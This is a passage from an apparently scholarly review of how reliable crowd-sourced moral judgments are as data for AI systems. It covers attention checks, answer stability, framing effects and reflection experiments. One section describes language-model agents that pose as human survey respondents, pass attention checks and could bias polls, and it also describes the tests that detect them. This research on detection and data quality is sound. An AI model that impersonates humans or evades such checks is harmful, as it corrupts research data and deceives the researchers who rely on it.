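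In the second experiment, 50 of 144 participants failed the check, and the researchers made them repeat it until they passed. Most needed only one more try. These 50 then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, close to the $2.96 and $2.02 offered by those who had passed immediately. This is good evidence that the careless participants had missed the wording rather than that they had unusual attitudes to prices. It also suggests that researchers can often get careless participants to read the question instead of excluding them. Moral questions may be different, since whatever makes people impatient with surveys could also be related to their views on euthanasia or punishment. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with moral questions.

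Near-unanimous answers limit how much random clicking can remain after screening. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, at least 99.2 percent of the answers to each of three easy pairs favored the same patient. Random clicks would favor the other patient half the time, so at most 1.6 percent of the answers to any of these pairs can have been random. Skimming could still go undetected, because the favored patient had the stronger claim on most of the listed features, and a respondent who glanced at only one or two would probably have made the same choice.

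### How strict to be

The number of people researchers remove depends greatly on how difficult they make the checks. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran three surveys to challenge the Moral Machine's findings about driverless cars. All three asked respondents what day yesterday was and what they had eaten for breakfast. Two also tested recall, asking whether the questions had been about a self-driving car or a human driver, and whether there had been an option to treat people equally. One of those two added a puzzle in which respondents had to set slider X to 15, slider Y to a number above X that is divisible by 10, and slider Z to any number above Y.

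| Survey | Source of respondents | Checks | Recruited | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prolific, a platform for research participants | Breakfast, recall, puzzle | 3,003 | 647 (21.5%) |
| 2 | Mechanical Turk | Breakfast, recall | 1,004 | 157 (15.6%) |
| 3 | Mechanical Turk | Breakfast | 1,009 | 16 (1.6%) |

Surveys 2 and 3 are the fairer comparison because they used the same marketplace three months apart. Its workers are unlikely to have become ten times as careless in that time, so most of the difference probably comes from the recall questions. A person can consider each crash carefully and still forget afterward which options were available. The puzzle tests arithmetic as well as attention, but these totals don't show how many people it alone removed.

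Bigman and Gray registered their exclusion rules in advance, so they couldn't choose the strictness that gave the result they liked best. But registering a rule doesn't show that it is the right one, and exclusions can change which answer has the majority on a close moral question. If researchers remove 15.6 percent of a sample and 53 percent of the rest choose one answer, its share among everyone recruited could be anywhere from 45 to 60 percent, depending on what the excluded people would have said. A 93 percent majority would still be at least 78 percent.

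It also matters whether a failed check removes one session of a respondent's answers, as in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, or all of them, as in the later study by Keswani and colleagues. If a conscientious respondent fails 2 percent of checks, they have a 33 percent chance of failing at least one over ten sessions with two checks each. Excluding people for a single failure would thus remove a third of conscientious respondents, while excluding sessions would remove about 4 percent of their work.

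Boerstler and colleagues screened participants before the first question, admitting only Prolific members who had completed at least 50 earlier tasks and had approval ratings of at least 98 percent. They later dropped anyone who answered fewer than 300 of the 600 questions. In ETHICS, relabeling by other workers also removes some careless labels, but it can't distinguish them from sincere minority views. Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, offer recommendations for different levels of screening, which is sensible because the checks work so differently.

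### Answers written by language models

Researchers designed these detectors to catch people who don't bother to read, but a language model processes every word. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys by itself, using a commercial model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and a general prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the program receives an invented age, income, education and home state, and it records its answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It pauses for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse as a person might, and makes occasional typing mistakes.

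Westwood gave the program 20 published attention checks 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. The program also handled reverse-worded items correctly on standard personality scales, so consistency indices would be little help in detecting it. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

Stricter attention checks can make this problem worse. Suppose that software writes 100 of 1,000 responses and passes every check, while a fifth of the 900 human respondents fail one. Removing those 180 people leaves 100 machine answers among 820, so the machの share rises from 10 to 12 percent. The formula for random answers cannot correct the result either, since a model's answers may all point in one direction. If true support is 60 percent and every machine answer is yes, measured support in the original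 sample is 64 percent. Fewer responses are enough to distort a close result deliberately. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, before the 2024 US presidential election.

Westwood showed that the program can pass the checks, but not how many such programs are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that a program completing a survey from a link is much less of a threat than one that can join a panel, build up a credible history and escape the platform's own monitoring. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but their distinction between the two kinds of program is fair.

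Evidence on how common bots are in surveys is mixed. Before Westwood's study, Rodriguez and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Creating a Bot-tleneck for malicious AI*, judged 18.9 percent of a Mechanical Turk sample to be possible bots based on their written answers, while Google's automated test flagged only 1.7 percent. Odd answers can also come from people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman reports that apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and took surveys for money.

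Prolific funded a larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that most of the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detector.

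Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide better evidence because they first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five of the 12 tests reliably separated these people from commercial AI agents, and the ordinary attention check was not one of them. The most effective test checked for unnaturally fast or evenly timed keystrokes and suspicious pasting. Others used transparent text that only software would read, or tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for a person. In the in-person group, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five tests. Across the seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not reliably different from the in-person rate.

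The five tests also caught every fully automated agent that independent experts had designed without knowing what the tests were. An expert who knew the tests and could practice on them built an agent that always evaded them, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. Such an agent is unprofitable for now, but that wouldn't deter someone who wants to influence a result and doesn't care about the money. Attention checks no longer show that a respondent is human, but researchers can still detect most automated answers if they vary the tests and keep them secret. The problem mainly affects new data. Mechanical Turk workers labeled ETHICS before anyone could buy an agent of this kind.

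Zhang and colleagues included one moral question, about how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33 and the in-person group 0.86, but once the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Screening may have removed machine-generated answers, but it may also have removed the moral judgments of real people who use AI to answer surveys and see nothing wrong with it.

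Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who consult a chatbot while answering are harder to detect than software working alone. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts the reported use of language models in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third. Such help matters most for surveys that ask people to explain their moral views in writing. Researchers can tell from a keystroke record that someone pasted an explanation, but not whether the chatbot supplied the view or only worded the person's own.

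## Repeated and reworded questions: how stable moral answers are

Even a person who reads every question and answers it without a chatbot's help may answer differently a week later. *Response stability* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked about the same case again. Surveys that collect moral judgments for AI systems usually ask each question only once, so their designers can't know how many answers would have changed on another day.

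### The same patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability by mixing six repeated pairs of patients into each session of their kidney surveys. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each repeated pair appeared once per session in the smaller study and twice in the larger one. The surveys swapped the patients' sides at random and listed their features in a new order, so that participants would be less likely to recognize a pair and repeat their last answer from memory. Many participants dropped out, leaving 19 of the 30 and 52 of the 82 with enough answers to analyze.

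For each person and pair, the researchers calculated

stability = (times the person chose their more frequent choice) / (times the person saw the pair)

Someone who picks patient A in 8 of 10 presentations scores 80 percent. The lowest possible score is 50 percent, but a person who answered 20 presentations by coin toss would score about 59 percent on average, because the tosses rarely split evenly. People with high scores also contradict themselves more often than one might expect. If a person picks A 86 percent of the time, any two of their answers have a 24 percent chance of conflicting.

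The larger study contained three easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed, and three disputed ones. Participants made their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the disputed ones. In the most evenly divided pair, patient B would gain twice as many years of life as patient A and could work longer hours, but A had waited longer, had an elderly dependent and wasn't obese. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. In the smaller study, answers to the one pair that clearly divided people were about 90 percent stable.

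Carelessness is an unlikely cause of the wavering on the disputed pairs. Boerstler and colleagues dropped the sessions with failed attention checks, and about a quarter of all the remaining answers would have to be random to cause this much wavering. The near-unanimous answers to the easy pairs leave room for very few random clicks. Misclicks are also unlikely, since a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 percent of the time.

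Skimming is harder to rule out, because someone who reads only the top two features may choose differently when the order changes. But in all three disputed pairs, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. Stability was also no higher among answers that took at least 9 seconds. Screening out fast answers would therefore have removed little of the inconsistency.

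The better explanation is that the disputed pairs were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each choice from the gap between the two patients' totals, using each participant's weights in the Bradley–Terry formula. They did not ask participants how difficult the choices felt. Answers to the disputed pairs tended to be less stable when the gap was smaller (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability). The number of features on which the patients differed mattered less, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five.

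This estimate is partly circular because the researchers calculated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so wavering on a pair would make it look close. In their larger follow-up, Keswani and colleagues avoided this by calculating the weights from the other pairs only, and still found that answers were less stable where the gap was small.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of two sessions from the same person made the same prediction 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent for the overall models of two different people. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Each overall model was fitted to all of a person's sessions, while a model of a single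 session was fitted to at most 60 answers and so contained more error. Even a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule reached only 89 percent agreement between sessions.

### Few changes of mind

Changes in people's moral judgments would be welcome if they came from reflection. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for signs of reflection using six sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. In two sessions about a week apart, 288 people who had passed attention checks rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it."

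On average, 49 percent of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14 percent reversed their judgment by crossing the midpoint, for example from "should" to "should not." Reversals were rarest, at 8 percent, in a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. They were most common, at 20 percent, in one about someone who could redirect poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Participants who reversed changed their ratings substantially, by 3.6 points on average.

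A third round, with 241 of the same people, gave the best evidence about the cause of the reversals. People who had reversed their verdict on a dilemma had almost five times the odds of reversing it again, whereas someone who has found a good reason to change a verdict should usually keep the new one. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. People can misremember why they changed an answer, but few of these changes seem to have come from reasoning.

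Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to dilemmas about sharks and runaway trains were about as stable as their answers to the general statements in two standard moral questionnaires. This partly answers the concern that such strange dilemmas reveal little about ordinary morality.

### Order and wording

The changes so far went in both directions, but others are predictable because question order or wording pushes most people the same way. Much of the early evidence came from people with no training in philosophy. Some philosophers replied that experts would do better, an argument called the expertise defense, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and found order effects about as large as non-philosophers'.

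They then gave philosophers a better chance to resist order effects in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. In one case, Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Some participants saw a version of Push with a trapdoor instead. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The rating of Push hardly changed.

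The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24 percent rated the two cases the same, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. Philosophers who defend the principle of double effect often appeal to this moral difference, so the strength of their evidence depends partly on which case people read first.

The effect of wording was larger. Participants read about a disaster that would kill several hundred people, and chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving them all. When the options described how many people would "be saved," 32 percent of the philosophers and 43 percent of the other academics chose the gamble. When the options described how many would "die," with the same numbers surviving, the figures were 79 and 83 percent.

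Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took roughly twice as long as the rest, but the effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had a stable opinion about them, although those groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Asking respondents whether their views are settled is therefore a poor way to identify stable views.

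An earlier finding that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse the principle of double effect did not replicate. In 2012, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the principle after seeing the cases in one order and 46 percent after seeing them in the other, but in 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent. Some philosophers may therefore hold general principles more firmly than verdicts on cases.

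Some of these effects may not be errors. Someone who sees Push first and then judges Switch more harshly may be revising one verdict to fit the other. Someone who reads that "200 people will be saved" may take it to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because the same words had less influence when the question came second. Framing effects have held up well, according to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, while research on priming, the supposed influence of barely noticeable cues, has repeatedly failed to replicate.

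The format of a moral question can matter as much as its wording. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants in which the moral ranking of two acts could reverse depending on whether people judged them separately or side by side. Developers may therefore get a different ranking of chatbot answers when raters score them one at a time than when raters see them in pairs.

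### How often the frame decides

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, used results like these to estimate the chance that framing determines a person's answer. In one experiment, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Among participants who first read about a stranger buying the car, 88 percent judged the lie worse when the buyer was a friend. Among those who read about the friend first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22 percent chance that the order determined any given participant's answer. Across all the statistically significant effects in the collection, the average chance was about 20 percent.

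Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing makes moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replies that a judgment with an 80 percent chance of staying the same when the framing changes may be reliable enough to accept provisionally, and that strongly held everyday convictions are probably more stable than judgments about dilemmas.

The 20 percent figure is uncertain because a difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the frame. People who change in opposite directions cancel out. In the car example, the true share could be from 22 to 46 percent. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers should show both versions to the same people.

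The average also depends on which studies are included. Demaree-Cotton left out effects that were not significant, which would have lowered the average. The analysis also left out experiments that asked people to choose an option but not whether it was morally right, and these would probably have raised it. The 47-point gap among philosophers in the disaster cases came from an experiment of this kind. Moral Machine players also chose outcomes, so 20 percent may be too low for data like theirs.

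An average of 20 percent could mean that everyone is vulnerable some of the time or that a fifth of people are vulnerable all the time. Researchers could solve the problem by removing people only if the second were true. Demaree-Cotton suspects the answer is somewhere in between. The repeated dilemmas suggest that instability is widespread, since 54 percent of participants reversed at least one verdict but few reversed more than two of the six.

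### Average, discard or record indecision

When one person gives several conflicting answers, a researcher has to decide how to record them as data. The right method depends on whether the person has a settled view, which the researcher can't tell from the stability score alone. Three invented respondents show the problem.

| Answers over ten sessions | Stability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
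| A A A A B A A A A A | 90% | A settled view and one slip |
| A A A A A B B B B B | 50% | A change of mind |
| A B B A B A A B A B | 50% | No settled view |

Averaging works if the person has a settled view and each answer is that view plus some random error. A few answers then remove much of the error. Someone who gives their real answer 86 percent of the time will give it at least twice in three attempts 95 percent of the time. But averaging would combine the old and new opinions of the respondent who changed from A to B, and an odd number of answers from the respondent with no settled view would produce a majority by chance.

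Repeating a question also can't remove the effect of its wording if every session uses the same words. A researcher could vary the wording and average the results. For the philosophers in the disaster cases, the average would be about 56 percent in favor of the gamble, a figure that neither version produced. That average reflects a settled opinion only if the two wordings shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they do.

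Discarding unstable answers assumes that they reflect no view worth counting. That is reasonable for random clicks, but the unstable answers in the kidney surveys came mostly from close calls, which reveal the most about how a person weighs one feature against another. Discarding them would also remove answers from all but 5 of the 52 participants, since only those 5 were perfectly stable.

Removing people who give inconsistent answers would also favor those who weigh fewer considerations. Keswani and colleagues found that people who relied on fewer features gave more stable answers. A respondent who always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents will rarely change their answer, while one who tries to balance eight considerations often will. Removing the second respondent would make the data more consistent and the resulting model more accurate, but only by leaving out a more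 complicated view.

A researcher can record indecision as a finding, without assuming a settled view, by reporting that the person leans slightly toward A or has no preference. This approach fits the evidence on close calls best, but it leaves open whether the person is indifferent, torn between two strong claims, or still working out an opinion. Keswani and colleagues face a similar problem in interpreting participants who came to rely on fewer features over time. The participants may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence, or they may have discovered what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones.

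Adding a "neither" option helps, but choosing it once is weak evidence that someone will stay undecided. In the study of dilemmas, about as many people moved to the midpoint as moved away from it between the first two rounds. A researcher would do better to repeat the disputed cases and ask people who contradict themselves whether they changed their minds or never had a firm view.

Boerstler and colleagues add that who gets a kidney matters to the patients even when a respondent is indifferent between them. A hospital that knows its respondents are undecided can draw lots or refer the case to a committee. If it has only their forced choices, it may give the kidney to whichever patient they happened to favor that day.

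## Experiments on reflection: whether slow judgments are better evidence than quick ones

Rawls wanted judges to inquire carefully before they reached a verdict. Online surveys record how long each answer takes, so a researcher who agrees with Rawls might keep the slow answers and discard the quick ones. This makes sense only if extra time changes people's verdicts and the changed verdicts are better evidence about right and wrong. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on whether time changes verdicts, but whether it improves them is largely a philosophical question, because nobody has a list of correct verdicts to check them against.

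Nearly all of the experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, such as those about runaway trains. Researchers usually call approving of the sacrifice *utilitarian*, because it produces the best total outcome, and refusing it *deontological*, because that respects a right or a duty. These labels describe people's answers, not the thinking behind them. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that an even split between the two answers could come from people who answered at random or who asked themselves what a virtuous person would do.

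### Time pressure and mental load

Most of the experiments test the *dual-process* theory that Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed in 2001. According to the theory, the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley triggers a quick negative emotion, and people refuse to push unless slower, effortful reasoning about harms and benefits overrides it. The thought of diverting the trolley with a switch is much less upsetting, so more people approve of doing that. If the theory is right, anything that interferes with reasoning should make people less likely to give utilitarian answers, such as approving of the push.

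Greene and colleagues tested this in 2008 on 82 people. As Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains, participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and responding whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers by an average of three-quarters of a second, but it did not slow their deontological answers or change their verdicts. Greene and colleagues took the slowdown as support for the theory, but the theory had also predicted fewer utilitarian answers, which the experiment did not find.

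Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, found that the time people had to answer changed their verdicts on some dilemmas. They gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas and asked whether the sacrifice in each was morally right. After reading each one, half of the students had 8 seconds to answer and the others had to wait three minutes. Three of the dilemmas involved physically harming someone as a means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. In these, 52 percent of the hurried answers were "no," compared with 31 percent of the delayed ones. In a second experiment, they told 80 students either to answer at once or to deliberate, and the result was almost the same, 50 and 32 percent. In the other seven dilemmas, time made no significant difference.

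It is less clear that reasoning caused the change. Suter and Hertwig also had 34 students spend three minutes on a distraction and then answer intuitively. These students said "no" 31 percent of the time, as often as those free to deliberate. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the students were thinking unconsciously. A simpler possibility is that the alarm fades after a few minutes, whatever a person does in the meantime.

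A much larger experiment suggested the opposite. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, recruited 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering.

| Sacrifice | Approved under time pressure | Approved after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting a trolley with a switch | 66% | 59% |
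| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Diverting deadly fumes in a hospital | 59% | 55% |
| Throwing an injured person off a lifeboat | 46% | 51% |

Over all four dilemmas, approval averaged 49 percent under pressure and 45 percent after a delay, a difference that could be due to chance. In the footbridge case, where Greene's theory should hold best, hurried people were significantly more willing to push. Some of them may not have finished reading. If 29 percent had answered at random, approval would have risen from 15 to 25 percent. But random answers would move approval toward 50 percent in every dilemma, and approval of the switch moved away from 50 under pressure, so carelessness can't explain the whole pattern.

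Tinghög and colleagues also tested 311 Swedish students, tiring half of them with an attention task and, in some sessions, making that half remember long numbers. The treated students approved of 46 percent of the sacrifices, compared with 51 percent in the control group, a difference that could again be due to chance. Men approved of 53 percent and women of 44 percent, a larger difference than either treatment made. Changing the mix of respondents could therefore affect a dataset more than changing how long they think.

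Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Besides time limits and mental load, these included studies that tired people out beforehand or told them to think carefully. Rehren put the results on a common scale:

g = (average approval with more reflection − average approval with less) / standard deviation

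The pooled g was 0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. When opinion is evenly divided, that is a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points. Even this may be too high, because small studies that contradicted the theory seem to be missing from the journals. When Rehren adjusted for the missing studies with a standard method, the estimate fell to −0.02. *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere* (Houston, 2010), an unpublished Harvard master's thesis, reports four online experiments, with 686 people by Rehren's count, and no loss of utilitarian judgment.

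A small effect is still possible. Studies that checked whether their treatment had worked averaged 0.11, which was just significant. Yet studies that combined several treatments, and so should have had the strongest effect, averaged −0.09. Rehren also found that about 81 percent of the variation was among results from the same study, and very little was between studies. In Tinghög and colleagues' data, for example, time pressure raised approval in one dilemma and possibly lowered it in another. Reflection may therefore change some verdicts even if its average effect is near zero. Rehren excluded studies that asked what people would choose instead of what they thought was right, so the estimate applies less directly to the Moral Machine and the kidney surveys.

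### What people weigh when they think

Someone who refuses to push the man may object strongly to harming people, or may care little about saving them. *Process dissociation*, which Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates the two by adding cases in which the harm would do more damage than it prevents. In those cases, concern for outcomes and the objection to harm both favor refusing. Write U for concern about outcomes and D for the objection to harm. Then

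U = P(refuse when harm does more damage) − P(refuse when harm saves more)

D = P(refuse when harm saves more) / (1 − U)

Suppose a person refuses to cause harm 90 percent of the time when the harm would do more damage than it prevents, and 50 percent of the time when it would prevent more than it does. U is 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.40, and D is 0.50 / (1 − 0.40), or 0.83. Greene's theory predicts that reflection raises U. In the 12 studies that allowed this analysis, Rehren found an average effect of 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23. Because the interval includes zero, the prediction remains unconfirmed.

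Ng, Luke and Gawronski used a related model that also measures a general preference for doing nothing. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, while their sensitivity to consequences did not change. This is nearly the reverse of what the dual-process theory predicts, but it makes sense if the reasons that come to mind are often rules, such as a rule against killing. Quinlan and Cohen object that neither model accounts for mistakes. If someone tries to save the most lives but miscounts, the formulas treat the error as a lack of concern for outcomes.

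### Puzzles, second answers and arguments

Researchers can also encourage reflection before the dilemma appears. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, had some participants complete the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, before the dilemmas. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5. These participants gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas than those who had not done the puzzles first. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two later teams, one with 298 participants, that did not find this effect.

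Paxton, Ungar and Greene also gave people a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strength of the argument mattered more when people had time to think about it. This result is more interesting than a general shift toward utilitarian answers because it suggests that reflection helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. It did not replicate either. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered attempts, with 347 and 717 Czech students. Two minutes of reflection made no difference to the argument's influence in either sample, and the strong argument had at most a very small advantage.

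Comparing groups can't show what a particular person would have said with more time, so Bago and De Neys (2019) asked each participant twice. Participants first answered against a tight deadline while holding a pattern of dots in memory, then answered again with as much time as they liked. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) reports that the large majority of people who ended with a utilitarian answer had already given it the first time, rather than first refusing and then reasoning their way to it.

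People who answer twice might repeat their first answer only to look consistent. Bago and De Neys checked this against a group who answered just once, without a deadline. Utilitarian answers made up 85.4 percent of that group's answers and 84.5 percent of the final answers in the main study, so giving a quick answer first did not noticeably shift the later ones. But people found the utilitarian choice far easier to approve in these dilemmas than in the footbridge case.

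Extra time alone may do little because people have nothing new to think about. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a dilemma, read reasons for their choice, reasons against it or both, and then chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their choice more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small, and most people kept their original choice. Participants also rated the reasons for their choice as better than the reasons against it.

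A few minutes may be too little time to reflect. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* compares students in a moral philosophy course with students in other courses, and reports that the philosophy course changed its students' moral views. But researchers can't keep survey respondents for a semester. A lecturer also chooses which arguments students hear, so the change could come from more reflection or from the particular philosophy on the syllabus.

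### The veil of ignorance

The same doubt applies to a much shorter exercise. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) adapted this to individual dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. People first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be anyone affected, and then judged the ordinary version of the case. This made them more likely to favor the greater good in a trolley-style dilemma, a medical dilemma, a real choice between two charities and a policy question about self-driving cars. Further conditions showed that neither practice with probabilities nor general practice in taking other people's perspectives explained the effect.

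This change is clearer than those in most of the experiments on time, but the exercise also steers people more strongly toward a particular answer. In the footbridge case, a person who is equally likely to be any of the six people involved has a 5/6 chance of dying if nobody pushes and a 1/6 chance if somebody does. In general, if k of n people will die, the risk behind the veil is k/n, so minimizing the risk means minimizing the number of deaths. Anyone who does the exercise as instructed and wants to live will arrive at the utilitarian answer. The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning in the 1950s to defend utilitarianism. Rawls refused to let his imagined choosers assume that they had an equal chance of being anyone, and he reached different principles.

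The exercise can remove a bias only if the participant has one. In earlier research that Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76 percent of people wanted self-driving cars to save the most lives, but people would rather buy one that protected its passengers. Imagining that one might be the pedestrian is a reasonable way to correct that sort of self-interest. But a participant judging the footbridge case is not one of the six people at risk and gains nothing either way. For this person, the veil mainly replaces the question of what one person may do to another with the question of which gamble to accept, and the gamble leaves out the difference between killing someone and letting someone die. The same arithmetic would favor a surgeon who kills a healthy patient so that the organs can save several others.

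The veil is also only one way to be impartial. Savulescu and colleagues point out that a strict egalitarian would presumably toss a coin to decide whether to divert the trolley, giving all six people a 50 percent chance of survival. A researcher who corrects judgments with the veil has already chosen one account of equal treatment over another. Comparing the veil with a different impartiality exercise, such as asking participants to imagine justifying the push to the man on the bridge, would show how much of the shift comes from impartial thinking in general.

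### Greene's case against intuition, and Berker's reply

Slow thinking usually corrects a mistake in the bat-and-ball puzzle, but De Neys calls it a fallacy to assume that the same holds in ethics, because even in arithmetic deliberation doesn't guarantee the right answer. To decide whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder, people can work through the steps or guess "no" because all the numbers are even. On problems where the shortcut gives the right answer, people with lower scores on tests of cognitive capacity did better than those with higher scores, who more often chose the long method and made mistakes. De Neys concludes that we can't tell whether an answer is correct just from knowing how someone reached it.

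Greene's more careful argument, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* summarizes it, is that the intuitions behind deontological theories come from an emotional response to "up-close and personal" harms. That response evolved when humans could hit or push each other but could not kill at a distance by pulling a lever. Whether the killer touches the victim seems to make no moral difference, so an intuition that depends on touch is not reliable evidence about right and wrong. Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* presents the evolutionary part of this argument before defending intuition: if natural selection shaped people's intuitions, they should track what helped their ancestors survive, which need not be what is right.

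Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the psychology adds almost nothing to this argument. Its crucial premise, that touching the victim doesn't matter, is itself a moral judgment. Greene reached it by the usual philosophical method of thinking about cases, and brain scans and response times could not have established it. Berker also argued that evolution presumably shaped people's concern for saving lives too, so an evolutionary origin can't be a reason to distrust only one kind of judgment. And the difference between personal and impersonal harm does not match the difference between deontological and utilitarian judgments very well.

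Suter and Hertwig's results support this last point. Hurrying people increased refusals only when the harm was both physical and a means to an end, and many philosophers think that using a person as a means matters a great deal morally. The quick "no" may therefore be responding to something morally relevant. *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* adds that non-utilitarian judgments depend on a complex combination of factors and are nothing like crude gut reactions. It also mentions an experiment in which a drug that reduced bodily arousal led to more deontological judgments, whereas a theory that attributes these judgments to gut feeling would predict fewer.

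Greene replies to Berker that science can still reveal what people are reacting to, which they often can't report themselves. That seems right, and it describes how researchers use evidence of racial bias. An experiment shows that a patient's race affects the answers, and researchers add the moral premise that it shouldn't, which nearly everyone accepts. The premise that touching shouldn't matter is also plausible, but if the same answers depend on whether the man is used as a means, a researcher who discards them is taking a side in an ongoing dispute over whether that matters.

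Greene has since accepted that utilitarian answers are not reliably slower, but still holds that different mental processes produce the two kinds of answer, mainly because of studies of brain damage. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, for example, have weaker emotional reactions and are much more likely to approve of sacrifices. Patil et al. (2021) also link utilitarian answers to better reasoning on a range of other tests. These findings may still support the distinction between emotion and reasoning, but they give no reason to sort answers by response time.

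### Intuition as a skill

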